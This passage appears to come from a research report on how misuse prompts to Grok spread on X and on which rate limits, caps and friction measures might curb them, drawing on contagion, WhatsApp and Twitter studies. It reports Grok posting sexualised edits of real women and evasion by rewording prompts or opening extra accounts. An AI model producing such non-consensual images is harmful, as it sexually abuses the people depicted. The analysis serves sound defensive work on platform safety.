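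### Mistaking similarity for influence

Suppose Ana asks Grok to undress a classmate, and a week later her friend Ben does the same. Ben may have copied Ana, or both may have got the idea from the same news story. They may also be friends partly because they find the same cruel things funny, in which case Ben might have done it anyway. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties *homophily*, and it can produce data that look like contagion when nobody has influenced anybody.

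Exposure data can seem to show copying even when users don't influence each other. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 users, and everyone follows 20 people from their own group. In the first group, 10% will make an abusive request this week whatever others do, and in the second, 1% will. A researcher who pools the groups will find that about 2% of users who follow no requesters make a request themselves, compared with 7% of those who follow one and almost 10% of those who follow two. The rate rises only because users who follow more requesters are more likely to be in the first group.

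*The Role of Network and Identity in the Diffusion of Hashtags* (2024) makes a similar distinction for hashtags that signal group membership. A user's network determines whether they see the hashtag, and their identity then helps determine whether they use it. Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, such as age or politics, but they have seldom measured whether users enjoy humiliating strangers.

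Random assignment removes the problem. If researchers randomly choose who sees whose behaviour, the people who see many adopters are, on average, like the people who see few. Any difference in what the two groups then do must come from what they saw or from chance.

### A health forum with assigned contacts

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, applied this idea to whole networks. The 1,528 participants, recruited from health websites, created anonymous profiles and each received six or eight "health buddies" whom they could not contact. When someone registered for a new health forum, their buddies got an email inviting them to join. Only participants could find the forum, so advertising and news could not affect who joined.

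Centola randomly placed people in either clustered networks, where a person's buddies were often each other's buddies too, or random networks, where they mostly weren't. There were six pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 people per network. Every trial began with one person and ran for three weeks. Registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks and reached 53.8% of people on average, compared with 38.3% in the random ones.

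People were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after the first. A third invitation raised the chance again, but by less. Further invitations had no clear effect, but few people received that many.

Reinforcement also affected whether people came back after joining. Fewer than 15% of those who joined after one invitation returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. If misuse prompts spread similarly, users who see several people make abusive requests may be more likely to continue after making their first.

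There are two reasons for caution in applying this to Grok. Every new invitation came from a different buddy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a second person from that of a second reminder. A buddy's registration also revealed little about the forum's quality, whereas people who see a public call to Grok can also see the result, so a second example may add less.

Joining the forum was easy and respectable, so Centola expected reinforcement to matter even more for behaviours that are demanding or break social norms. Public sexual abuse certainly breaks norms, but it takes very little effort.

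### Bots that shared hashtags

*Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) describes a Twitter experiment with 39 bots that passed for human and gathered about 25,000 followers. When a user followed one bot, the others tried to get that user to follow them too, so many people followed several. The bots then promoted eight new hashtags, including one that encouraged flu vaccination and one for photos with a celebrity's face edited onto a turkey.

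The researchers fitted models of simple and complex contagion to the retweets. In the complex model, the chance of a retweet depended only on the number of different accounts, and it rose steeply around a threshold. The complex model fitted better whatever the researchers assumed about how many tweets people saw.

This is good evidence that three tweets from three accounts have more effect than three from one account, but weaker evidence for a threshold. The simple model predicted too few retweets after a few exposures and too many after many, and differences between users could also cause that error. If eager users retweet early, the remaining users are harder to persuade, so later exposures will seem less effective.

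Using bots also only partly removed the similarity problem. The hashtags were new and the researchers chose when to promote them, but users decided how many bots to follow, and people who follow back any account that follows them may also retweet more freely. The experiment also measured retweets, which are closer to reposting Grok's picture than to making a request.

### What a famous name adds

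For *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues persuaded 46 Indonesian celebrities and organisations, with a combined 7.8 million followers, to hand over control of some of their tweets. During a vaccination campaign in 2015 and 2016, the researchers randomly chose the content and timing of up to 33 messages from each account.

They also randomly chose whether the celebrity wrote a message or retweeted one by an ordinary user. When a message reached someone through a celebrity's follower, Twitter showed only the names of the original author and that follower, so the reader couldn't see that the celebrity had retweeted it. Messages that visibly came from the celebrity got 70% more likes and retweets than similar ones whose readers couldn't see the celebrity's involvement.

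Fame therefore makes a post more persuasive as well as more widely seen. If this holds for misuse prompts, a request by Musk would produce more imitators than a stranger's request seen by the same number of people. But some people probably retweet a famous person because they expect their own followers to like the post, and that motive wouldn't lead them to make a request of their own.

People who saw two messages were twice as likely to retweet as those who saw one, and those who saw three were 2.5 times as likely, with little increase after that. Alatas and colleagues call this consistent with complex contagion, but simple contagion predicts almost the same pattern. If each exposure has an independent 1% chance of leading to a retweet, the total chance is 1.99% after two exposures and 2.97% after three. The doubling would show reinforcement only if it referred to the chance at the second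 exposure alone, and Alatas and colleagues seem to mean the total.

Their campaign also illustrates the difference between sharing a message and acting on it. A follow-up phone survey found that people with more exposure to the campaign knew more about the hashtag and where the vaccines came from. It found no effect on their own decisions to vaccinate, but it could have missed a substantial effect because few respondents would have had a child due for vaccination at the time.

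### Exposure curves on Twitter

Observational data cover far more people than these experiments. For *Differences in the Mechanics of Information Diffusion Across Topics* (2011), Romero, Meeder and Kleinberg collected more than three billion tweets and studied the 500 hashtags with the most users. They counted someone as a user's contact if the user had addressed them by name at least three times. They then calculated an *exposure curve*, which gives the chance that someone who hasn't used a hashtag will do so after one contact has used it, after two have, and so on.

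On average, the chance peaked at about 2% after two to four contacts and then fell. The curves for different topics varied in "stickiness", the height of the peak, and "persistence", how well the curve stays near its peak as exposures add up.

Political hashtags were unusually persistent, meaning that a fifth or sixth contact still made people more likely to use them. Romero and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to use these tags because taking a public position may alienate friends. "Idioms", such as tags that invite users to name something they can't live without, were sticky but not persistent, so people joined in quickly or not at all. The typical idiom had 26,319 users, nearly twice as many as the typical political tag, but each person used it a third as often.

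The bikini trend gave people a formula to fill in with their own material, as an idiom does, but taking part could also lose them friends, as using a political tag can.

Romero and colleagues say these curves are useful for prediction but don't necessarily reveal causes. Similarity between users is probably easiest to mistake for influence with political hashtags, because people who talk to each other about politics often agree already. The sample includes only hashtags that became popular, so it can't show how people respond to the ones that failed.

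*Multiple Spreaders Affect the Indirect Influence on Twitter* (Shuai, Ding and Busemeyer, 2012) measured how often Twitter users retweeted someone they didn't follow, depending on how many people had passed that person's tweets on to them. Retweeting generally increased with the number of go-betweens, but it was lower with two than with one. The researchers suggest that the second go-between was repeating what the user had already seen. But they counted a go-between only if the user had retweeted through that person, so more go-betweens automatically meant more retweets, which makes the general increase weak evidence of reinforcement.

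### Crowded feeds

Some people need more exposures because they miss most of what appears in their feeds. Gomez-Rodriguez, Gummadi and Schölkopf (2014), in *Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions*, studied 5.7 million active Twitter users in the summer of 2009, when feeds were still chronological. The chance that a user retweeted any given tweet was steady up to about 30 incoming tweets an hour. Beyond that, each doubling of the flow reduced the chance by about 36%.

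Hashtags showed the same pattern. The peak chance of adoption was about ten times as high for users with the quietest feeds as for those with the busiest. Limited attention alone can produce a pattern that looks like complex contagion. Someone who notices one tweet in ten will need, on average, ten times as many exposures as someone who notices every tweet, even if each tweet they notice has the same independent chance of persuading them.

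The overloaded users also had larger audiences. About 95% had more than 200 followers, whereas 86% of the others had fewer than 100. Well-connected users might therefore take longer to copy a misuse prompt but expose many more people to it once they did. X's current recommender system weakens the comparison, because it chooses what users see first and could put an abusive image at the top of a very crowded feed.

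The average number of exposures before people copy a behavior can mislead for a related reason. In March 2013, about three million Facebook users changed their profile picture to an equals sign in support of same-sex marriage. The review *Complex contagions* reports that State and Adamic found people had seen an average of eight friends do so before joining in, and that they interpreted this as reinforcement. But the average would also be eight if every exposure had an independent one-in-eight chance of success, so evidence of reinforcement has to show that the chance rises from one exposure to the next.

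### Visible popularity

X shows users how many people have liked or viewed a post. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how such counts affect people's choices. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the song and band names. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts.

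In all eight worlds, downloads were spread less evenly across songs than they were among people who chose without seeing the counts. The hits also differed from world to world, though the songs and the kind of listener were the same. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

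In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Both inequality and unpredictability increased. This may be partly because people tend to try whatever is at the top of a list, whether or not they care about its popularity.

Visible counts could similarly turn one of many equally effective misuse prompts into the standard one, largely by luck. The bikini request may have become the best-known version in January only because it had an early lead. There was only one such wave, so nobody can check whether the same prompt would become the favourite again. Salganik and colleagues studied how downloads were divided among songs, not whether counts made people download more, so their music experiment doesn't show that popularity increases the total amount of abuse.

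### Abusive comments

The most relevant experiment studied abuse itself. Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, paid 667 people recruited online to take a short quiz and then comment on a political article. Half got an easy quiz and half got a very hard one, which put them in a worse mood. The first three comments under the article were either civil or abusive. Two experts who didn't know which version a participant had seen judged whether each new comment was trolling, meaning that it was offensive, irrelevant or meant to provoke.

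| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil comments first | 35% trolling | 49% trolling |
| Abusive comments first | 47% trolling | 68% trolling |

Earlier abusive comments raised the odds of trolling by 68%. The share of comments that were trolling rose by less, from 35% to 47% after the easy quiz. Cheng and colleagues think the abusive comments showed people that others shared their reactions and made expressing them seem more acceptable.

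Their analysis of 16.5 million comments on CNN's website supports the same conclusion. It compared users with no earlier flagged posts who had joined a thread where someone else's comment was flagged for abuse with similar users who had joined a thread without one. In their next discussion, 2.2% of the first group wrote a flagged comment, compared with 1.7% of the second. Users chose their own threads, so some of this small difference may reflect the kind of people who join arguments.

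The experiment shows that ordinary people can become more abusive after seeing abuse, and random assignment rules out similarity between people as the explanation. It doesn't show how many examples they need, because the researchers varied only whether the first three comments were abusive. Participants could also read what earlier participants had written, so many of those who started with civil comments probably saw some trolling too. Some participants may have been retaliating against the trolls instead of copying them. The experiment also counted an off-topic joke about Donald Trump as trolling, which is very different from asking an AI to undress a stranger. More than a third of comments were trolling even in the calmest condition, so the social barrier to trolling was already low.

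### Why people make sexualised images

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 showed participants different numbers of people making sexualised AI images and then measured whether the participants made their own. Recent surveys give some idea of motives.

In a survey described in PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, people who had made sexual deepfakes most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or were showing off. About 22% said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that American teenagers who had made fake nudes of their peers gave arousal, curiosity, peer pressure, revenge and bullying as reasons.

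A curious person needs to see only one working example before copying it, but peer pressure usually requires several peers. Showing off could fit either pattern, since a public request offers an immediate audience but impresses people less once everybody is doing it.

Relatively few people seem willing to take part. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) cites research by Umbach and colleagues in which 3.2% of adults across three countries reported some involvement with deepfake pornography. Respondents may hide this behaviour, and the figure could rise as easy-to-use tools spread. Fontana and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey that found strong opposition among Americans to making and sharing these images, which supports the idea that users risk disgrace by requesting them in public.

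Marns and Hollett (2026) studied which heterosexual men said they would be willing to make sexual deepfakes. Attitudes that minimise or excuse harm predicted willingness, but personality traits such as a lack of empathy did not after the researchers accounted for age and education, according to Culture Reframed's *Exploring a potential link between personality traits, sexual assault attitudes*. The men were also more willing when the target was a celebrity than when she was someone they knew. Hollett sees the result as promising because attitudes are easier to change than personality, as he explains in Edith Cowan University's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation*. But attitudes could also change for the worse, since someone who sees dozens of strangers treat such edits as a joke may come to think them less harmful. The study can't confirm this, because it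 measured attitudes and willingness at the same time and did not change either.

### One example or several

Misuse prompts are suited to simple contagion because a user can try one in seconds, usually sees the result within minutes and needs no one else to take part. As *Complex contagions* explains, posts people can share with one click tend to spread after a single exposure, and writing a sentence under a photo takes little more effort.

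The main argument for complex contagion is that people risk disgrace by making a misuse request in public. The spread of political hashtags and the rise in trolling after earlier abuse both fit the idea that a risky act feels safer when others have taken part.

This risk is small for somebody with an anonymous account and friends who find the edits funny, but large for a teacher who posts under her own name. Misuse prompts probably spread by simple contagion among people who are already willing to use them and by complex contagion among those who hesitate. Willing users would copy first, so a prompt could start spreading from isolated examples. Hesitant users would join later, if at all, once requests had become common enough to seem normal. This judgement is based on indirect evidence, and the number of hesitant users is particularly uncertain.

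To test whether users are more likely to copy a request when they see more people make it, X could randomly vary how many requests users see and how many callers those requests come from. Suppose a million users see one request, another million see three requests from the same caller, and a third million see three from different callers. If each exposure has an independent 0.1% chance of causing adoption, about 1,000 people in the first group will make their first such request, and about 3,000 in each of the others. If 10,000 people in the third group do so but no more than 3,000 in the second, users are responding to the number of different callers they see.

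Under simple contagion, three exposures should produce at most three times as many adopters as one, because the most willing people adopt at the first exposure. A ratio well above three would be strong evidence of reinforcement, since differences between users can't produce it. A ratio below three would be harder to interpret, because a few very willing users could hide reinforcement among everyone else.

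It would be wrong to leave abusive pictures online for this experiment. X could run it with a harmless craze, such as putting bikinis on toasters, but users would then have no disgrace to fear. Records from January 2026 are a better option. Researchers could compare users who saw abusive requests from one person with users who saw the same number from several people, and count how many in each group then made their first request. Because users may resemble the people whose requests they see, and so act alike without influencing each other, researchers would need cases where exposure was random, for example if X was randomly testing changes to its feed at the time.

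## What simulations and messaging apps show about rate limits

A rate limit caps how many calls a model answers in a given period. X could impose one without knowing whether people copy a misuse prompt after seeing one example or several, because fewer answered calls leave fewer examples to copy either way. No known study has measured the effect of such a cap on a publicly callable model. The nearest evidence comes from WhatsApp, which began tightening its forwarding limits in 2018, and from simulations of sharing on WhatsApp and Twitter.

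### What a cap can count

The simplest cap limits how many calls each user can make. One requester can then show a prompt to fewer audiences, but a thousand new users can still each make a first call. The cap also restricts people who call Grok often for good reasons, such as checking facts.

X could instead cap the number of edits per target. That would have helped Maddie, the student whose photo one stranger after another asked Grok to make more revealing. But the first edit would still have gone through, and the same users could have moved on to somebody else. The cap would also have to exclude ordinary questions. Otherwise a politician's supporters could make enough trivial requests under a post to reach the cap, and nobody could then ask Grok to check the post.

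A cap on how many times Grok answers the same wording acts most directly on copying. Once Grok reaches the cap, anyone else who copies the prompt gets no answer. Users can get around the cap by changing the wording, and it can also block harmless requests that many people word the same way. "Is this true?" is one of the most common requests to Grok, and people probably ask it most when news breaks and they most need an answer.

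Finally, X could cap calls to the whole feature. Suppose it had limited Grok in early January to 35,000 images a day, the average for the nine days before Musk's posts. Grok would have posted 93% fewer images. But if 41% of the remaining images had still been sexualised images of women, Grok would have posted about 14,000 of those a day. The cap would also have blocked harmless requests as often as harmful ones.

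### Slowing and stopping on WhatsApp

Early versions of WhatsApp let users forward a message to as many as 256 chats at once. The company later cut this limit to 20 and, after a six-month test, to five. According to an update to its original announcement (WhatsApp, 2018), the test "significantly reduced" forwarding, and the limit of five took effect worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020, WhatsApp said its earlier limits had cut total forwards by 25%. It also announced that users could forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times.

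Two weeks later, the company reported a 70% drop in these highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). This figure may overstate how much less of this content people saw, because a video that someone saved and posted as a new message would no longer have been counted. Forwarding had also risen sharply at the start of the pandemic, so some of the drop may have been a return to normal.

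*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) simulated forwarding limits on networks built from real WhatsApp groups. The researchers joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia through invitation links, and linked any two groups that shared a member. In each simulation, one random user sent a message to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups. Everyone in those groups saw it and had a set chance of forwarding it under the same limit.

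The lower limits slowed the message by a factor of about ten, according to the paper's results, or up to a hundred, according to its conclusion. They did not stop it from reaching the whole connected network when people were keen to share it. One reason is that a user can still reach many people through a few groups. WhatsApp groups could then have 256 members, so a user who forwarded a message to five full groups reached up to 1,280 people. Another reason is that nobody in the basic simulation ever loses interest, so a limit can delay the message but is unlikely to end its spread.

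Melo and colleagues then gave messages a limited lifetime, keeping the forwarding limit at five. A message that circulated for 100 rounds reached more than half of the users, and when one lasted 150 rounds, nearly all users usually forwarded it. Slowing a message can therefore stop it if people lose interest before it spreads widely. In the real groups, about 80% of the images that appeared in more than one group lasted no more than two days. If a limit made a 12-hour spread take five days, most such images would be forgotten before they got far. But when the researchers paced the simulation by the actual gaps between posts, 60% of users in the Indian network saw the message within 200 minutes, even with the limit of five.

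Delay should be more useful against misuse prompts than against rumours, because the company running the model can change it in the meantime. X announced its block on revealing edits two weeks after Musk's posts. If a prompt starts with 100 adopters and the number doubles every day, it will reach about 1.6 million in two weeks, as long as there are enough people left to recruit. If the number doubles every ten days, it will reach only about 260.

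*Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) later examined how people behaved under the real limits. It analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and concluded that users could easily get round the restrictions. When WhatsApp had flagged a picture, video or other file as forwarded many times, identical copies often circulated without the flag. This was true of 59% of the duplicated content. This is probably because WhatsApp counts forwards along a chain, so the count starts from zero when a user uploads the same file again. WhatsApp can't easily recognise the file itself because messages are encrypted. X can read public calls and see the pictures Grok makes, so it could count copies that WhatsApp misses.

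*From Fake News to Real Protests*, which examined 13 million messages from July 2022 to January 2023, also found that organised groups in Brazil kept using WhatsApp for political campaigns despite the limits. The limits were not enough to end such campaigns, but this finding does not show how large the campaigns would have been without them.

### Limiting breadth and depth

WhatsApp's caps limit breadth, the number of people each user can pass a message to. A platform could also limit depth, the number of times a message can be passed on. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022), in *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth*, compared the two limits in a mathematical model. They wanted to make what people hear more accurate without anyone having to judge which messages are true. In the model, each person who relays a message may drop it or change its meaning, so messages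 that have been relayed more times are less reliable.

In one example, each person hears from three others, messages travel up to four steps, and a true message has a 15% chance of becoming false at each step. A person at the end of these chains hears 58 true messages and 63 false ones. If the platform blocks messages that have travelled four steps, the person hears 22 true and 18 false. If it instead limits each person to hearing from two others, the person hears 19 true and 12 false.

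The fall in volume carries over to misuse prompts, but the gain in accuracy doesn't, since a changed prompt may work as well as the original or better. The depth cap reduces the total from 121 messages to 40, and the breadth cap reduces it to 31. Breadth caps are powerful because their effect compounds with each step. With three contacts each, there are 81 people four steps away, but with two there are only 16, so removing a third of each person's contacts removes 80% of the most distant sources.

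Jackson and colleagues also derive the breadth cap that gives the largest surplus of true messages over false ones. If people have *k* contacts on average and pass on a message with probability *p*, this cap always keeps *p* × *k* at or below 1. That product plays the same role as R, so the cap would also keep a cascade from growing. But the model leaves out messages that reach someone by several routes, so it can't show how a cap affects reinforcement.

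A depth cap would be hard to apply to misuse prompts because X would have to know who had copied whom, and users change the wording as they copy. Limiting breadth is easier. McAdams suggested to Duke Today (2022) that Twitter could limit how many people see any given retweet in their feeds, and X could do the same with public calls. Such a limit would help most if a few calls get most of the views. In the earlier example, 99 replies in 100 have 44 views and the other has 100,000. Capping views at 1,000 would reduce the mean from 1,044 to 54, and an R of 2 to about 0.1, while affecting only one reply in a hundred.

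### Combining measures

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated several measures using 10.5 million Twitter posts about false or misleading claims during the 2020 US election. For each of the 454 bursts of activity in the data, they fitted a model that predicts the number of posts in each five-minute interval from how many followers earlier posters had, with attention fading over time. They then simulated the bursts again with each measure in place.

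Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that removing every post about a claim within 30 minutes reduced total posts by 94%, while removing them after four hours reduced the total by 56%. They also tested "virality circuit breakers", which limit the spread of a fast-rising topic without deleting posts, for example by no longer recommending it. A breaker that lowered virality by 10% after four hours cut total posts by 45%, nearly as much as removal after the same delay.

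The model calculates virality from the logarithm of the number of followers reached, so that 10% cut is larger than it sounds. For an audience of a million, taking 10% off the logarithm is equivalent to reducing the audience to about 250,000. A platform that showed a rising topic to 10% fewer people should expect a much smaller benefit.

The breaker also has to catch most of the bursts, which seems unlikely for election rumours. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore combined modest versions of several measures:

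- a breaker on 5% of bursts after two hours, with a fifth of those removed entirely after four hours
- prompts to users that reduced sharing by 10%
- continued bans on accounts that Twitter had already removed
- bans after three separate incidents for verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers

A modest package of breakers, bans and reduced sharing cut posts by 53%. A stronger package, with twice as many breakers, faster action and wider bans, cut them by 63%. The breaker in the modest package affected only one burst in 20, so most of that package's benefit must have come from the bans and the reduction in sharing.

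These results come from a simulation that assumes simple contagion and does not represent who follows whom. The researchers left out bursts that the model fitted poorly, and they say it would probably fail if a story got substantial news coverage, as the Grok wave did. The model also counts posts about a claim, including posts that dispute it, whereas adopting a misuse prompt means making a new request. The broad finding that several partial measures can add up probably applies to Grok, but the percentages may not.

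X can apply a limit to every matching call before anyone sees a result, because its own system produces Grok's output. Twitter lacked this advantage in 2020, when it had to find posts that users had already written.

### One abusive image per user

The sample Fontana and colleagues collected in February and March 2026 gives a rough estimate of what a per-user cap would do. It contains 1,526 abusive cases from 839 users, so a cap of one case per user would have prevented 687 of them, or 45%. A cap of two would have prevented 517, or 34%. A cap of five would have prevented at least 17%, though the nine most active users may account for almost all of that reduction.

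The strictest of these caps still allows every user's first case, so it doesn't directly prevent any adoption. But if each case has an audience of the same size, removing 45% of cases lowers R by 45%. That would end a cascade with an R of 1.5 but only slow one with an R of 2.

The true reduction in cases could be much larger, because the sample probably included only about one in six Grok replies. Suppose 1,000 users each make six abusive requests. A cap of one request per user would prevent 5,000 of the 6,000, or 83%. A random sixth of those requests would contain about 1,000 cases from about 665 users, and the same calculation would give a reduction of only 34%.

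But this cap requires X to recognise an abusive request to count it. If X could do that reliably, it would have no reason to allow even the first. A cap that doesn't depend on recognising abuse would have to count all images, which would restrict other users much more. Fontana and colleagues found about 50,000 image conversations from 19,998 users. Allowing each user one image over the five weeks would have blocked about 30,000 images to prevent between 687 and 1,526 abusive ones.

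A daily limit would be more practical. The nine most active users averaged 34 abusive images each in the sample, which suggests a true average of around 200, or five to six a day. A limit of ten images a day might not affect them. A limit of one a day would prevent more than 80% of their abusive images, but it would also stop ordinary users from correcting a harmless picture that came out badly.

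The known restrictions on Grok's public account limit who can request images (the paywall) and what they can request (the January block), rather than how often. X may also cap the number of requests, but any cap in place in February and March still let those nine accounts get 309 abusive images in the sample alone. It is unclear whether X has tightened it since. In its test on Threads, Meta let users mute the assistant's account, which changes what that user sees but not how many calls the assistant answers.

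### Extra accounts

People can get around a per-user cap by opening more accounts. During Brazil's 2018 election, campaigners may have used foreign phone chips to evade WhatsApp's restrictions on spam, according to a fact-checker quoted by Poynter (2019). Fontana's team spread its data collection over ten accounts, partly because X was more likely to limit or block a single account making all the requests.

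With a cap of one abusive image per account, the nine most active users would have needed 309 accounts to make as many images as they did. The paywall makes this expensive because each account needs its own subscription. Without the paywall, a per-user cap would mostly restrain people unwilling to open another account. Those people still matter, because 161 of the 839 users were repeat requesters outside the top nine, and they made 548 of the cases.

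The way X words the refusal could matter too. If Grok replies that a user has reached a daily limit, onlookers learn that the request would otherwise have worked and can try it from their own accounts. They would learn less from a refusal that didn't mention the limit, but such a refusal would also confuse users who had done nothing wrong.

### Limits that tighten during a surge

WhatsApp applies its strictest limits only to messages that are already spreading. A message counts as frequently forwarded once people have forwarded it five times, according to WABetaInfo, a site that follows changes to the app. In 2022, WABetaInfo reported that WhatsApp had also limited users to sending an already forwarded message to one group at a time. These limits don't affect someone who sends a new photo to several family groups.

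X could likewise keep Grok's normal limits generous and tighten them when one kind of request surges. This would block many fewer legitimate callers than a permanent cap. In February and March 2026, about 3% of image conversations were abusive, so a cap that blocked images at random would have stopped about 32 others for every abusive one. In early January, when at least 41% of images were sexualised images of women, the same cap would have stopped fewer than 1.5 others for each of those, although the January figure uses a looser definition of abuse.

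A surge limit can also stop growth in the number of images, which under a per-user cap would keep rising with the number of users. If X allowed Grok to make only 100 edits an hour that change what a real person is wearing, Grok could post at most 2,400 a day, whether 3,000 people or 3 million were asking. At the height of the wave, Grok posted at least 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

Because users can switch to variants of a prompt, the limit would have to cover a type of edit rather than a particular wording. It would still catch some harmless requests, such as a man asking how he would look in a suit. During a surge, X could answer those users privately, so that they get their picture without giving onlookers a prompt to copy. But private replies would also let abusers continue out of sight, so X would still need to check the requests.

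## What randomised trials show about warnings, delays and extra steps

Friction is any added step, delay, warning or cost that leaves an action possible, such as an "Are you sure?" box shown before a post goes out. It is meant to change users' decision to call the model, whereas a rate limit stops users who have already decided. No known trial has tested friction on public calls to an AI model, but researchers have tested it on rude replies, false news and illicit pornography, which gives some idea of what it might achieve.

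### Why an extra step might work

Friction might interrupt an impulse. An angry or amused user may post something they would decide against ten seconds later. If so, any pause should help, even a blank screen, but it should make little difference to someone who planned the abuse.

A warning might also signal disapproval. If so, the wording should matter, a blank screen should have little effect, and people should behave somewhat better afterwards even when no warning appears.

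Some warnings may make people feel that somebody could identify them. These warnings should work best when they mention police or tracing, and worst where users believe they are anonymous.

Finally, the extra step may work simply because it takes effort. If so, it should reduce harmless actions as well as harmful ones, and the effect should last, because a click takes the same effort every time.

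### Asking Twitter users to reconsider

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a trial that Twitter ran in early 2021. Twitter randomly assigned 219,052 users either to a control group or to see a prompt when an algorithm judged their English-language reply offensive. The prompt showed them their draft and let them edit it, delete it or post it anyway. Over six weeks, the prompted users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, compared with 6.20 in the control group, a drop of 6.4%. A drop of that size in misuse requests would end a cascade only if R was barely above 1.

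Users posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Only 37% of the revisions the researchers examined were less offensive than the original, and some just put asterisks in a swear word. The prompt therefore led users to cancel or tone down about 17% of the replies it appeared on. The overall drop in offensive replies was smaller, partly because Twitter showed each user the prompt at most twice a day. Control users sent about six offensive replies each, but only about two of those met the conditions for a prompt.

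Showing the prompt more often might not have helped much, because users got used to it. They cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Even frequent offenders responded to the prompt when it was new. People who went on to trigger five or more prompts cancelled as often at their first as people who triggered only one.

The prompt also seemed to affect later behaviour. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer prompted users wrote a second reply that qualified for a prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. This is consistent with users taking the prompt as a sign of disapproval, though some may have just learned which words triggered it. There is weaker evidence that the prompt stopped users from posting on impulse. Katsaros and colleagues expected prompted users to regret and delete fewer posts, but deletions did not change. However, users deleted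 about 18 posts each during the trial, presumably for many unrelated reasons, which could have hidden a small effect.

Other people's behaviour changed slightly too. Of the responses to prompted users' replies, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% in the control group. A similar effect on other people could reduce copying on X.

Disapproval may reduce online hate even when it doesn't interrupt users. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) describes a trial in Nigeria in which randomly chosen clusters of X users could receive short celebrity videos as advertisements. Users in those clusters posted less hate during the campaign, and much of the reduction lasted after it ended. They also posted 4.6% less overall during the campaign, so part of the reduction in hate may have come from using X less.

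### Pausing before sharing news

*Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false* (Fazio, 2020) reports an online experiment that asked some participants to explain why a headline was true or false. Compared with the control group, they said they were less likely to share false headlines, while their willingness to share true ones did not differ. In Vanderbilt University's *Researchers say this simple trick could stop the spread of misinformation* (2020), Fazio argued that a pause helps people resist an initial urge to share. But the task also made participants think about accuracy, which a delay alone would not. The experiment also measured participants' stated intentions rather than their actual sharing.

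In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (2023), Guriev, Henry and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations. During the 2022 US midterm campaign, they showed 3,501 American Twitter users two true and two false political tweets and asked whether they wanted to share one. They randomly assigned participants to five groups.

| Before sharing | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet |
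| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing added | 28% | 30% |
| One more click to confirm | 24% | No effect |
| A message urging careful thought about false news | 17% | 38% |
| A link to a fact-check of the false tweets | 14% | 22% |
| A request to rate the tweets' accuracy and political slant | 14% | No effect |

The message reduced false sharing about three times as much as the extra click did, so effort can explain only a small part of the message's effect. Total sharing fell only from 58% to about 55%, so many participants seem to have switched to a true tweet instead of not sharing.

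Guriev and colleagues attribute the effects mainly to effort and to people's concern for their reputation as a reliable source. Changes in what participants believed about the tweets made almost no difference. Such messages may have less effect on Grok, because someone who asks for an abusive picture already knows what it is, whereas someone who shares false news by accident may be embarrassed to learn that it is false. If their friends find abusive pictures funny, thinking about their reputation could even encourage people to ask for them.

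TikTok has tried warnings on its live platform, labelling videos as unverified when fact-checkers couldn't confirm or debunk them. Irrational Labs, which designed the prompts for these videos, reports in *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok* that they reduced shares by 24%. That is a large effect for a small change, but the firm has an interest in the result. As in the news experiments, many people who shared these videos probably meant no harm.

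### Twitter's change to the retweet button

On 20 October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Twitter began showing users who pressed the retweet button a screen that encouraged them to add a comment. They could still retweet without one. According to Twitter (2020), retweets fell by 23%, "quote tweets", which include a comment, rose by 26%, and the total of the two fell by 20%.

This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so it is weaker evidence than a trial. The election was changing what people wanted to share, and Twitter altered its recommendations and trending topics around the same time. An independent count suggests the button had an effect. GDELT Project's *Visualizing Twitter's Evolution Jan 2012* shows daily tweets dropping from about 500 million to 400 million starting on 20 October, then beginning to recover after Twitter reversed the change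 on 16 December. This timing makes coincidence less likely, although the election was also over by the time of the reversal.

The effort explanation fits this case well, because the screen reduced sharing in general. It doesn't seem to have made people think much, since 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word. *Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024), which covers more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets, also found that sharing fell significantly more for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones. An average drop can therefore hide groups that barely responded, and on X these might include the people most inclined to abuse.

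Twitter also reported a 29% fall in quote tweets of posts it had labelled as misleading. According to MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020), the company credited a prompt that warned users before they shared such posts. This figure has the same weakness, because Twitter gave no comparison with similar users who saw no prompt.

### Warnings to people seeking illicit sexual material

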